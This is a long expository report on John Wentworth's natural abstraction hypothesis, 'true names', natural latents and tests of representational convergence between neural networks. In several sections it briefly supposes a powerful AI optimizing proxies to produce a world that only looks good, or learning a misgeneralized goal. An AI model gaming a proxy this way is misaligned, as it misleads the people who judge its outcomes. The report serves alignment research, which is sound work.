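# The natural abstraction hypothesis as grounds for true names, and its critics

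## What true names and natural abstractions are, and how one is meant to support the other

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. Since 2020, John Wentworth, an independent researcher, has been developing the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that very different minds looking at the same world settle on roughly the same concepts. If it is true, the concepts alignment needs, such as values or agency, may have exact mathematical definitions that keep working even when a powerful system optimizes against them. Wentworth calls such a definition a "true name". How much the hypothesis supports the search for true names is disputed.

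### Goodhart's law and the leaking radio

The search for true names is a response to Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy for a goal tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimizes the proxy. In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) Wentworth retells the story of a Soviet nail factory. Planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails it made, and got vast numbers of nails too small to use. They switched to rewarding total weight and got lumps of steel. Number and weight had both been decent measures of useful output when nobody was trying to maximize them.

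An imperfect proxy can still be safe to optimize. If its score is within some small amount ε of the true value for every outcome, then the outcome that scores highest on the proxy is at most 2ε worse than the best one available. The planners' proxy was close to the true value for ordinary nails but far from it for thumbtacks, and optimizing it moved production from nails to thumbtacks. Wentworth therefore treats Goodhart's law as a failure of generalization.

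Many people conclude that every measure must eventually fail this way. Wentworth's counterexample is a piece of secure electronic equipment that gives off a faint radio signal. To keep an adversary from learning the device's secrets from this leak, its designers ensure that the leak has zero correlation with the signals inside. The adversary still recovers information about those signals from fourth-order statistics, because correlation only measures linear relationships. Suppose an internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the leak equals its square. The correlation is zero, yet anyone who sees a leak of 0 knows that the signal was 0. The squares of the two quantities do correlate, and that correlation is a fourth-order statistic because it averages products of four factors, while ordinary correlation averages products of two.

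Suppose the designers require zero mutual information instead. Entropy, written H(X), is the average uncertainty about a quantity X, in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a toss of a two-headed coin has none. Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another, where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. In the example with the squares, the signal has an entropy of about 1.58 bits, and the leak reveals about 0.92 of them even though the correlation is zero. Mutual information is zero only if the two quantities are statistically independent. Hearing the leak then leaves an eavesdropper's odds on every possible secret unchanged, regardless of their ingenuity or computing power.

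The guarantee has two limits. Engineers cannot confirm from a finite number of measurements that mutual information is exactly zero, so they have to argue for it from the design. The guarantee also covers only the leak to which they apply it. If the device broadcasts its secret scrambled with a random key, the broadcast alone has zero mutual information with the secret, but an adversary who can also read the key from the device's power consumption can recover the whole secret. This failure is not a flaw in the definition, which the engineers should have applied to all of the adversary's observations together.

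### Why alignment would need true names

A true name is a mathematical formulation of a concept that keeps working as intended under strong optimization. To show where alignment would need one, Wentworth starts from a deliberately naive plan in which people label outcomes as good or bad and developers train an AI to pursue the good ones. People will sometimes label bad things good, so the system learns to produce what looks good, and a powerful enough system might produce a world that only looks good. Even with perfect labels, the system may learn a goal that matches them only in the situations it was trained on, much as evolution selected humans for reproduction but humans now use condoms to avoid it.

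A true name for human values would solve the problem of bad labels. So might a "pointer" to values, from which a definition could follow automatically, much as an efficient market produces a working standard for nails without anyone writing it down. Wentworth also allows for substitutes such as corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it. He wants true names for "optimizer" and "goal" to address the problem of a goal that goes wrong outside training, so that researchers could check whether a trained system contains an optimizer aimed at the wrong thing.

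Work on any of these soon leads to more basic concepts, including abstraction. Wentworth explained why in an interview, *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (Filan, 2022). People care about trees and windows, and hardly at all about fluctuations in quantum fields. The world consisted of quantum fields long before people's models of it included them, so human values must range over variables in those models. A definition of values therefore needs an account of what those variables are and what, if anything, they correspond to in the world.

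A true name is not strictly necessary. Competitive markets and reputation solved the nail problem long before economists had robust mathematics for either, and one-time pad encryption was secure before anyone could prove it. Wentworth grants that alignment might also go well by luck. But people have got markets and encryption badly wrong many times, and he expects that without the true name, nobody would notice that an alignment technique had failed until it was too late.

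### The natural abstraction hypothesis

An abstraction is a small summary of a system that keeps the information needed for certain predictions and drops the rest. It is natural if a wide range of minds would come to use it. *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, a guide by three of Wentworth's critics, traces the key ideas to a sequence of posts he wrote in 2020. His example in *Alignment By Default* (2020) is "tree". The concept leaves out the position of every molecule and the pattern of the bark, and keeps the information relevant to things far from the tree. Wentworth pointed out that several kinds of neural network, trained only to predict their data, had developed a simple internal representation of it, sometimes a single neuron.

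In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth splits the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary far smaller than the system can hold all the information about it that is relevant far away. Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of other minds learn and use approximately the same summaries. He regards the first two as empirical and hopes to prove theorems about convergence.

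The reason to expect abstractability is that most details of a system don't help predict what happens far away or much later. When balls bounce around in a box, each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about their initial positions. Before long, an observer can use the starting state to predict only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged: the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box. Physicists describe a gas with much the same few quantities.

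Wentworth's fullest illustration, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, is a gear turning in a gearbox. With n atoms in the gear, it takes 3n numbers to give all their velocities, and n is enormous. For predicting the rest of the gearbox one number is enough, the speed of rotation. An observer can get that number from any little patch of the metal, by averaging the motion of the patch's atoms around the gear's center so that their random rattling cancels out. No patch lets the observer work out how a particular atom on the far side is rattling. Once the observer knows the rotation, in fact, the rattling in one patch carries no further information about the rattling in a distant one. The same holds between gears, as Wentworth notes in *Anatomy of a Gear*: one gear's atoms are useless for predicting another's, apart from the speed they share in. (His later theory of natural latents turns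 these properties into formal conditions.)

Minds are supposed to converge on the same abstractions because every mind is far smaller than the world and has to predict things at a distance, so whatever its goals, it will want the few facts that still matter at that distance. Wentworth also argues from how children learn words. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and 2 to the power of that number of ways to sort them into apples and non-apples. A child who found the right sorting by elimination would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. Children manage with one or two, so they must already expect certain kinds of concept. This is decent evidence that humans share these expectations, but weak evidence about minds with a different origin. Neural networks are a better test for those minds, along with proposals such as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis,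 which holds that networks with different training come to represent the world in similar ways.

### Universality and redundancy

Chan, Lang and Jenner checked their understanding with Wentworth in person before writing *Natural Abstractions* (2023), the most detailed critique of this program. They found that people were conflating two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is the mathematical proposal that natural abstractions are functions of information that an observer could recover from many separate parts of a system, as with the gear's speed. Either could be true without the other, because minds might share concepts for reasons unrelated to redundancy, or redundancy might be a sound mathematical notion that fails to pick out the concepts minds use.

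Under universality, Chan and colleagues list four subclaims: most cognitive systems learn subsets of one relatively small stock of abstractions; that stock is roughly discrete; general-purpose minds can in principle learn all of it; and both humans and machine-learning models count as such minds. The third is needed because two minds could draw on the same stock and still overlap very little, in which case an AI might think in natural abstractions that people cannot follow. Under redundancy, they separate the basic idea from Wentworth's particular ways of formalizing it. Wentworth told them he was less confident in those formalizations than in most of the rest. They add that local interactions, noise and chaos make most information in our universe non-redundant. If most of it were redundant, the idea would be trivial.

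The discreteness subclaim is that minds use concepts such as speed and temperature rather than the continuous family of mixtures of them, with at most a little blurring between neighboring concepts. An observer can determine a gear's speed and temperature from any patch of it, but the same is true of any weighted sum of the two, such as three times the speed minus half the temperature. All of these are functions of redundant information, so redundancy cannot be what makes speed and temperature the natural concepts and the mixtures unnatural.

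True names depend heavily on concepts being discrete. If concepts blended into one another, a person and an AI could hold slightly different versions of "harm", and a definition that was exact for one would be only a good proxy for the other. Goodhart's law would then apply again. No theorem yet establishes discreteness, which is one of the gaps the critics found in the mathematics.

### From shared concepts to true names

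The inference from natural abstractions to true names needs five premises. The reconstruction is this report's own; Wentworth's essays supply the pieces.

1. Small summaries of the world exist that keep most of what a mind could usefully predict.
2. Diverse minds converge on these summaries as their concepts.
3. The concepts that alignment needs are among them.
4. Such concepts have an exact mathematical form, and people can find it.
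5. That form keeps working as intended under strong optimization.

Premises 1 and 2 are the natural abstraction hypothesis, and premises 4 and 5 together amount to the claim that true names exist and can be found. In 2021 Wentworth inferred the second claim from the first in a single sentence, writing that if the hypothesis holds, the shared concepts "can be precisely and unambiguously specified".

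Wentworth has two further reasons for thinking the ideas belong together. One comes from a remark in *Why Agent Foundations?* that true names can be recognized because they "show up all over the place". Researchers should therefore be able to study many different instances of a concept and extract the same formulation from any of them. The gear's speed is natural for a similar reason, except that it can be recovered from different patches rather than different instances. This method finds candidate true names, but Wentworth sets a harder test for accepting one. Researchers must show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

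The other reason is speed. By Wentworth's count, Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, took ten years to work out a handful of concepts. Wentworth would like alignment to progress faster than it would by relying on one genius every half-century. He told Filan that a good theory of abstraction should classify Shannon's mutual information as natural within mathematics, just as it should classify a water bottle as natural in this universe. Researchers could then use the same theory to test a proposed definition of "agency". Chan and colleagues think success on that scale is unlikely but perhaps still worth attempting.

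Their main doubt is a serious one for premise 4, and part of it comes from Wentworth himself. He counts agency and information as mathematical abstractions, unlike water bottles and sunglasses, which are physical ones. He also concedes that his framework, which rests on probabilistic independence, does not yet handle mathematical abstractions such as the algebraist's notion of a group. So the theory works best for things like gears and trees, and is least useful for the concepts that alignment researchers most want to define. Chan and colleagues suggest that a mathematical concept found in enough physical systems, as modularity may be in neural networks, could also become a natural abstraction of the physical kind, which would partly solve the problem.

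True names could exist without the hypothesis. Shannon had no general theory of abstraction, and Wentworth accepts that physicists defined force and mass precisely without one. The hypothesis would add a reason to expect true names for concepts that still lack them.

It is a limited reason, because premises 1 and 2 could both be true while any of the others fails. Premise 3, for example, might fail even if trees are natural abstractions, because human values might depend on accidents of human evolution that no other mind has reason to summarize. In 2020 Wentworth gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple representation of human values. In a later essay, he refers to their true name only "insofar as such a thing exists".

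Premise 4 could fail because a shared concept has no precise form. People share the concept of a fish but have still disagreed about whether whales are fish. Wentworth answers that a word like "fish" refers to a cluster of similar things, which has exact properties, such as its average member and the main ways its members vary, even though it has no exact boundary. That may well be enough for biology, but a system optimizing against a definition of "consent" would push toward borderline cases.

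As for premise 5, suppose an engineer rewards a machine for a gear's speed, measured at one patch on the rim. In ordinary gears, every patch on the rim indicates the speed equally well. That redundancy holds only for gears that nobody has tampered with, so the machine can still do very well by breaking off the measured patch and spinning it on its own. Exact definitions can fail too. Correlation has an exact formula that scientists in every field use with the same meaning, but it failed as a definition of "leaks no secrets" as soon as an adversary tried to exploit it.

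## The mathematics of natural latents, and what the theorems leave out

Wentworth's theorems bear on two of the five premises: premise 1, that small summaries of the world keep most of what a mind could usefully predict, and premise 4, that shared concepts have an exact form that people can find. He has tried several mathematical definitions of an abstraction, all based on information that survives over a distance or appears in many places.

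### Early definitions

The telephone theorem is about a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before, as in the children's game where players whisper a message down a line. No player can recover what an earlier player lost, so the mutual information between the original message and the latest version never rises. Since it also can't fall below zero, it must approach a limit. Chan and colleagues wrote out a full proof and showed that the best summary of the message available at each step converges too. Wentworth took the abstraction to be the information that survives.

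Suppose the message is two random bits, and every player repeats the first bit correctly but flips the second bit 10% of the time. After one step, about 0.53 bits of information about the second bit remain, and after ten steps less than 0.01. The first bit survives no matter how long the line is, so it is the abstraction.

This definition depends on which chain one draws through a system. Wentworth's next definition, in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, needs no chain. For example, we could start with the genomes of many members of a species, throw one away, and draw a replacement at random using the probabilities implied by all the others. We then repeat this many times, choosing a genome at random each time. A mutation that only one genome carried will usually vanish when that genome is replaced, while a stretch of DNA that all of them share will persist. Redundant information is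 whatever we can still learn about the original collection from the final one.

### Alice, Bob and natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025) presents the most developed version of the theory. It starts from a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions while using completely different concepts internally.

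Two agents, Alice and Bob, each learn a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be the states of two distant regions. Each agent explains the observables with a latent variable, a quantity that the model uses but the agent does not observe directly. Call Alice's latent A and Bob's B. The agents' predictions match exactly, a condition called agreement on observables:

P[X₁, X₂ | Alice's model] = P[X₁, X₂ | Bob's model]

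Each latent must also explain everything that connects the two observables. This is mediation, and for any latent Λ it means that

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

In words, once an agent knows the latent, seeing one observable is no further help in predicting the other. Redundancy is the condition that an agent could work out the latent from either observable alone, using some function f₁ or f₂:

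Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent Λ is a natural latent over two observables, X₁ and X₂, if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Real cases satisfy these conditions only approximately. The mediation error is the mutual information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. The redundancy errors are H(Λ|X₁) and H(Λ|X₂), the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one observable.

Temperature is the standard physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, two well-separated chunks that each contain a vast number of molecules both give very precise estimates of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the chunks, because chaotic collisions scramble everything else, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk provide no information about those in the other.

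Natural latents do not always exist. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ share some quantity that an agent can read off either of them with certainty, and are independent given that quantity. Suppose X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a written record of it that is wrong one time in ten. All four combinations of toss and record can occur, so the only quantity they share in this sense is a constant. A constant does not explain why the record usually matches the toss. The toss itself does, but a person who sees only the record still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the toss. Premise 1 therefore depends on the empirical question of how much of the world resembles the gas rather than the unreliable record.

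### Why Bob's latent determines Alice's

The central theorem is that any mediator determines anything redundant. Suppose B mediates between X₁ and X₂, meaning they are independent once B is fixed, and suppose R can be worked out from either one alone. Then, for a fixed B, the value of R worked out from X₁ must be independent of the value worked out from X₂. But the two values are always equal. If R could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independence would make them differ half the time. So R cannot vary once B is fixed, which means B determines R.

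When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about R that remains after learning B is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Then she flips it another 1,000 times. If she knew the bias, the first batch would not help her predict the second, so the bias mediates with no error. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average of about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. Most of that uncertainty comes from the roughly 6% of possibilities in which the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. In those cases, heads and tails are almost equally likely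 to be the majority in the first batch, whatever the second batch shows.

If we use 0.058 bits for both redundancy errors, the theorem limits Carol's remaining uncertainty about the median, after she learns the bias, to 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the two errors is zero, so a more careful calculation gives 0.058 bits. The median is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. Even if Carol knows that heads were the majority in both batches, seeing 900 heads in the first should lead her to expect about 900 in the second.

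Alice's latent A is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent B, whatever latent Bob uses, if and only if A is natural. This is the translatability theorem. If A is natural, it is redundant, and B mediates, so B determines A. For the converse, suppose the guarantee holds. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ is a mediator: someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more from it about X₂. A must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so A must be a function of X₂ too. This makes A redundant, and since A mediates by assumption, it is natural. Without that assumption, Alice could secure the guarantee with a constant, which is a function of anything.

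This is real progress on premise 4. Given a proposed concept and two parts of the world, researchers can check two precise conditions. If the concept meets both, it will translate into the model of any agent that satisfies the assumptions. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent determines the other, so the two carry the same information under different labels.

Translatability is weaker than convergence, though. If Bob uses X₁ as his latent, he has only memorized an observation. Alice's concept is a function of his memory, as a novel's plot is a function of its text, but he may never have formed the concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect real minds to use natural latents instead. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so it suits a system that can pass only limited information between its parts. They offer this as an intuition and have no theorem for it.

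### Stochastic and deterministic latents

The bias of Carol's coin fails the redundancy condition, since 1,000 flips reveal its first digit or so and almost nothing about its tenth. But it nearly satisfies a weaker condition, that once she has seen one batch, the other adds little information about the bias. The first batch gives her about 4.4 bits, and the second adds only about half a bit. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that satisfies mediation and this weaker condition a stochastic natural latent. The kind defined earlier is a deterministic natural latent.

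Stochastic latents are more general than deterministic ones, but they give weaker guarantees. Appending random noise to one produces another, so two of them need not determine each other. In April 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that whenever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. This is easy to prove when the conditions for a natural latent hold exactly.

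One reader illustrated the idea with a foggy mirror and goose pimples. The temperature explains both, and once you have seen the mirror, looking at your skin adds little to what you know about the temperature. You can't work out the exact temperature from either, so the deterministic latent would be something coarser, such as whether the temperature is in the range that fogs mirrors. This works only if goose pimples appear over much the same range.

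Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof in August 2025, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". The proof began by replacing the latent with a random draw based on X₁ alone. In *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* they had argued that this replacement increases the error at most ninefold. That argument scaled all the errors down until they were tiny, then used a formula that is accurate only for nearly identical distributions. But the scaling shrinks the probabilities along with the differences between them, so probabilities of 0.01 and 0.02 might become 0.0001 and 0.0002, with the second still twice the first.

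Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake after about 20 hours working through the proof. With Lorell's help, they strengthened their counterexamples until the error could grow without limit. Wentworth and Lorell at first thought the flaw might not be fatal, but after checking the code and the mathematics, they were more than 80% confident that it was fatal to a large part of their theory.

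The conjecture itself survived, and in January 2026 Harwood and Gillen came close to proving it for two yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to take either value, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*. In their numerical searches, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one, but they had no promising approach to a general proof. Lorell published one in August 2026, produced with language models and verified in Lean, a program for checking proofs. He proved that for any two observables with finitely many values, the best deterministic latent has at most 1,771 times the total error of the best stochastic one.

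Other researchers soon reduced that factor to 698 and then to 96. It needs to fall further to be of much practical use. With a factor of 96, a stochastic latent with a total error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that a deterministic latent exists with an error of at most about one bit, the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

The two main theorems of *Natural Latents* do not depend on any of this, because they use the deterministic definition from the start. Whether the conjecture is true affects how widely the theorems apply.

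### What the theorems leave out

Chan, Lang and Jenner published their critique in 2023, two years before *Natural Latents*. Wentworth accepted most of their objections to the theory, and the later work has answered some of them.

Calculating redundant information directly is infeasible for most real systems, because a table of how the patches of wood in one part of a chair depend on those in another grows exponentially with the number of patches. Wentworth hoped to make abstractions much easier to compute by proving that, given the abstraction, everything else follows a maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes as little as possible beyond a few known averages. A bell curve is an example. His proof turned out to be wrong, and he told Chan and colleagues that there was an 80% chance that the statement itself was false. *Natural Latents* does not rely on this result.

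The critics also objected that the theorems described infinite limits, whereas people use concepts at finite distances. The speed of a gear, for example, matters across a room but not in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and said he had left his proofs as sketches partly because he did not yet know the right way to handle finite approximations. The 2025 theorems largely meet this objection, since they apply to as few as two observables and measure every error in bits.

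The theorems still require Alice and Bob to make exactly the same predictions about those observables. Wentworth has said that the results can break down when the predictions match only approximately, although a version based on Ray Solomonoff's idealized theory of prediction partly avoids the problem. This gap is significant for alignment because a powerful AI would predict many things better than people do. The theorems could still cover subjects on which the AI has no advantage, perhaps including many everyday objects.

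Wentworth had also written that a central claim was "basically proven", namely that the information relevant far from a system fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The critics replied that the telephone theorem puts no limit on the size of the summary. If every player in a game of telephone repeats a million-bit message perfectly, the theorem holds and the summary is a million bits long. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited. Natural latents have no size limit either. For two copies of an encyclopedia, the natural latent is the entire text.

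The 2025 theorems also do not show that concepts are discrete. They give an exact form to all the information that two patches of a gear share, speed and temperature together, but a true name would have to pick out a single concept within that information.

A deeper objection is that the results depend on how one divides the world into variables. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are their positions, either one reveals which side they are on, so that information is redundant. But a physicist could equally well describe the particles by their center of mass and the distance between them. The distance does not reveal the side, so the information is no longer redundant.

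Wentworth replied that physics supplies a preferred division into variables. Because influences travel locally, he argued, it makes sense to treat each small patch of space and time as a unit, but not to use variables that blend five distant patches. He said that how one describes the inside of each patch makes no difference. Jenner still thought it perfectly reasonable to describe a large number of particles by their center of mass and their distances from it, although this mixes distant patches. He added that a series of local changes to overlapping neighborhoods can add up to a change involving very many variables.

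In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into observables, so the paper does not settle how to choose that division. Locality is a good reason to expect agreement about gases and gears, but it is less helpful with abstract concepts. If a rug, a sweater and a bottle are on the floor, you can't tell from the sweater alone that there are three objects, so "three" is not redundant across them. It might be redundant across many collections of three things, but then somebody has to decide that collections are the right observables. For "agency" or "values", nobody has yet said what the observables should be.

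The most important objection to using the theory on a real AI is that information theory does not account for how a mind encodes what it knows. The critics' example is a one-way permutation, which scrambles data in a way that is easy to carry out but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled version has the maximum possible mutual information with the original but is useless to anyone trying to read it. Wentworth agreed completely and said encoding had become his main focus.

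The translatability theorem does not address how hard the translation is to compute. If Bob stored Alice's latent in scrambled form, his version would still satisfy the mediation condition and hers would still be a function of his, but she might never be able to compute that function. An AI could likewise contain a concept that people have no practical way to find. Nothing obvious in ordinary training would make a network encrypt its concepts, so this extreme case is unlikely, but only experiments can show how simply real networks encode them.

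## Whether different minds converge on the same concepts

Wentworth hopes to prove theorems about premise 2, that diverse minds converge on the same summaries of the world, but he has said that the hypothesis as a whole needs experiments. In 2023 Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that more than three years of work had produced plenty of theory and no major experiment. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks the previous summer on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments only when they helped him find the right theory, and that the details he had yet to work out were the ones where it was hard to know what an experiment was measuring. That is a reasonable way to do early research, but it meant that other people had to collect most of the evidence.

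The evidence available in 2023 was mixed. Image-recognition networks often developed similar internal features and learned to classify examples in a similar order. But BERT language models from separate training runs generalized differently to new tasks, and small networks trained on group theory problems learned different solutions even when they had the same architecture and received the data in the same order. Most of these studies compared closely related networks. Since 2024, researchers have run a more demanding test by comparing networks trained only on images with networks trained only on text.

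### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, which the paper compares to photographs and sentences.

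A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its representation of that input. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, and the tenth number in one doesn't correspond to the tenth in the other, so Huh and colleagues instead compare each input's nearest neighbors, the inputs with the most similar representations. Suppose one photograph in a captioned collection shows a red sports car. In a vision model, its two nearest neighbors are a blue sports car and a red fire engine. In a language model, which is given only the captions, they are the blue sports car and a racetrack. The models share one of the two neighbors, so this photograph scores 0.5. The average score over all the photographs, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures representational alignment, the extent to which two networks represent the same inputs as similar.

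Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another by measuring how many of each photograph's ten nearest neighbors two models shared, in a set of 1,000 photographs of places. Models that did well on more of 19 standard vision tasks had more similar representations, while the weak models differed from the strong ones and from each other. However, 49 of the 78 models were versions of one small architecture trained on different collections of images, some of them synthetic, so the sample was less varied than it might seem.

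Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models using 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, three families of language models, and vision models trained in five ways. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors matched those of the vision models. But the scores reached only about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared about 1.6 of their ten neighbors on average. Chance would give about 0.1 of a neighbor, so the agreement is real. They leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference between the models.

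"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work well enough for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose models have less room to differ. Larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend to find simple fits to their data, which makes a large network less likely to use its spare capacity for a complicated representation that other networks don't share.

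They also give a mathematical argument for an idealized world. The world is a sequence of events, and each event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, from which an observer could work out the event. A network learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data and capacity, the similarity it assigns to a and b (the inner product of their representations) approaches, up to a constant,

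log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b)) ]

where P(a, b) is the probability of the two occurring close together. Suppose thunder and lightning each have a probability of 1%, and the pair has a probability of 0.5%. They then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm (to base 2) is about 5.6. Because pictures and sentences correspond one to one with events, their probabilities are the same, and a network trained on either will arrive at 5.6. Huh and colleagues found some support for this in a study of colors. Representations based on which colors appear near each other in photographs, and representations from language models, both came out roughly like human color perception.

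The argument holds strictly only when pictures and sentences contain the same information. Huh and colleagues note that no description fully conveys a total solar eclipse, and that a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph. They expect alignment to rise only as far as the shared information allows. They also warn that there may be no reason for narrow systems to converge, and that AI researchers may be producing human-like representations because they are aiming for human performance.

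### Corrections for chance and size

Larger models can look more alike than smaller ones even when they are not. Some measures show a good deal of similarity between unrelated networks when each representation has many more dimensions than there are inputs to compare. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to match by luck.

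To correct for both effects, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, shuffled the captions so they no longer matched their images, repeated the calculation many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data usually produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision from 0.86 to 0.45 on CKA, a measure that compares the similarities between all the inputs at once. On a measure based on nearest neighbors, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

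Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that even this agreement shows much similarity between the models. A collection of only 1,024 photographs may contain few other cars to match with a picture of a car, so both models choose the same ones. In a larger collection, the vision model might pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap among the ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so substantial overlap was possible.

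The overlap held steady when the number of neighbors stayed at 1% of the collection's size. For 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbors. Overlap among that many can show that both models group cars with cars, but not that they arrange the cars in the same way. Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement that remained after Gröger and colleagues' correction may be similarly coarse.

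Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with 55 language models. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newest models no longer followed the upward trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute much of this to the Wikipedia captions, which are often short and say little about what is in the picture. Among 21 language models, the correlation between alignment with vision and scores on a broad test of knowledge was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions of the images. It was still 0.59 when they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length. Alignment did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical word problems.

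With good captions, the overlap between vision and language rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. This supports the Platonic hypothesis much better than 0.16 does. But Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbors out of 1,024, so their result doesn't address the finding that agreement nearly vanishes at a finer grain. Longer captions may not help there. Koepke and colleagues tried descriptions of up to 500 words, and the gains stopped at 100 to 250. Agreement on broad categories therefore looks well supported and probably increases with capability, but nobody has shown the same for fine distinctions.

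### Translation without a dictionary

The best evidence for convergence comes from text-only models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a system that translates one model's representations into another's, trained without any examples of the same text represented by both. It is like learning to translate between two languages from a library in each, with no dictionary and no book in common. The system learns to produce output that looks typical of the target model, to recover the original representation when translating back, and to preserve the similarities between texts. If the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways, the system would have no basis for matching one model's representations to the other's.

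Jha and colleagues trained each translator on a million passages from each model, then tested whether a translated representation was closer to the right text than to any of 8,191 others. Across the 20 directions of translation between five models, this was true 82% to 100% of the time. Some of these successes were easy, because three of the models already represented text with such similar numbers that leaving a representation untranslated worked 99% or 100% of the time. But translation also succeeded between models where untranslated representations failed completely.

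The translators, trained on search-engine questions and Wikipedia passages, were less accurate on unfamiliar material. When Jha and colleagues tested them on medical records, accuracy fell from 99% to 60% for one pair of models and from 84% to 1% for another. The models may represent medicine differently, or the drop may have occurred only because the translators weren't trained on medical text. Either way, a translation that works on ordinary text may fail where people most need to check it.

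### Equal performance with different insides

Huh and colleagues expect strong models to have similar representations because few good ones exist. But good performance alone does not force networks to represent inputs in similar ways. Suppose one network computes two quantities, a and b, and adds them in its final layer. Another computes 100a and b, and its final layer divides the first by 100 before adding. Both give the same output for every input, but in the second, how close two inputs are depends almost entirely on a.

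Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, find that two-layer linear networks can have the same function with different representations, or similar representations with different functions. This remains true even if the networks must generalize well or be robust to noisy inputs. But robustness to noise in a network's own parameters forces it to use task-specific representations. So there may be a pressure toward convergence, but it comes from how the network has to operate and not only from the world it models.

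The differences can go beyond a change of scale. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes small networks that draw the same picture of a symmetrical skull. It contrasts a network whose internal parts reflect the symmetry with networks trained by the standard method, which usually handle the two sides through separate, tangled pathways. Someone who saw only the finished pictures might credit all the networks with a concept of symmetry. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in larger experiments, one group of networks can outperform another even though its members resemble each other less.

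### From similar geometry to shared concepts

Alignment scores are therefore not well suited to testing premise 2. A low score does not rule out shared concepts, since multiplying or dividing by 100 translates between the two adding networks. A high score does not establish shared concepts either, because comparing neighbors does not test for mediation or redundancy. To show that two networks share a natural latent, researchers would have to identify a variable in each and check it for both conditions.

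*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity between networks also doesn't settle what their representations are about. If two networks both respond to cows, and also to horses seen on a dark night, they may share the concept of a cow and make the same mistakes, or they may share the concept of something that looks like a cow. The networks would be equally similar in both cases. The difference is crucial for a true name, because a system under strong optimization could produce things that only look like cows.

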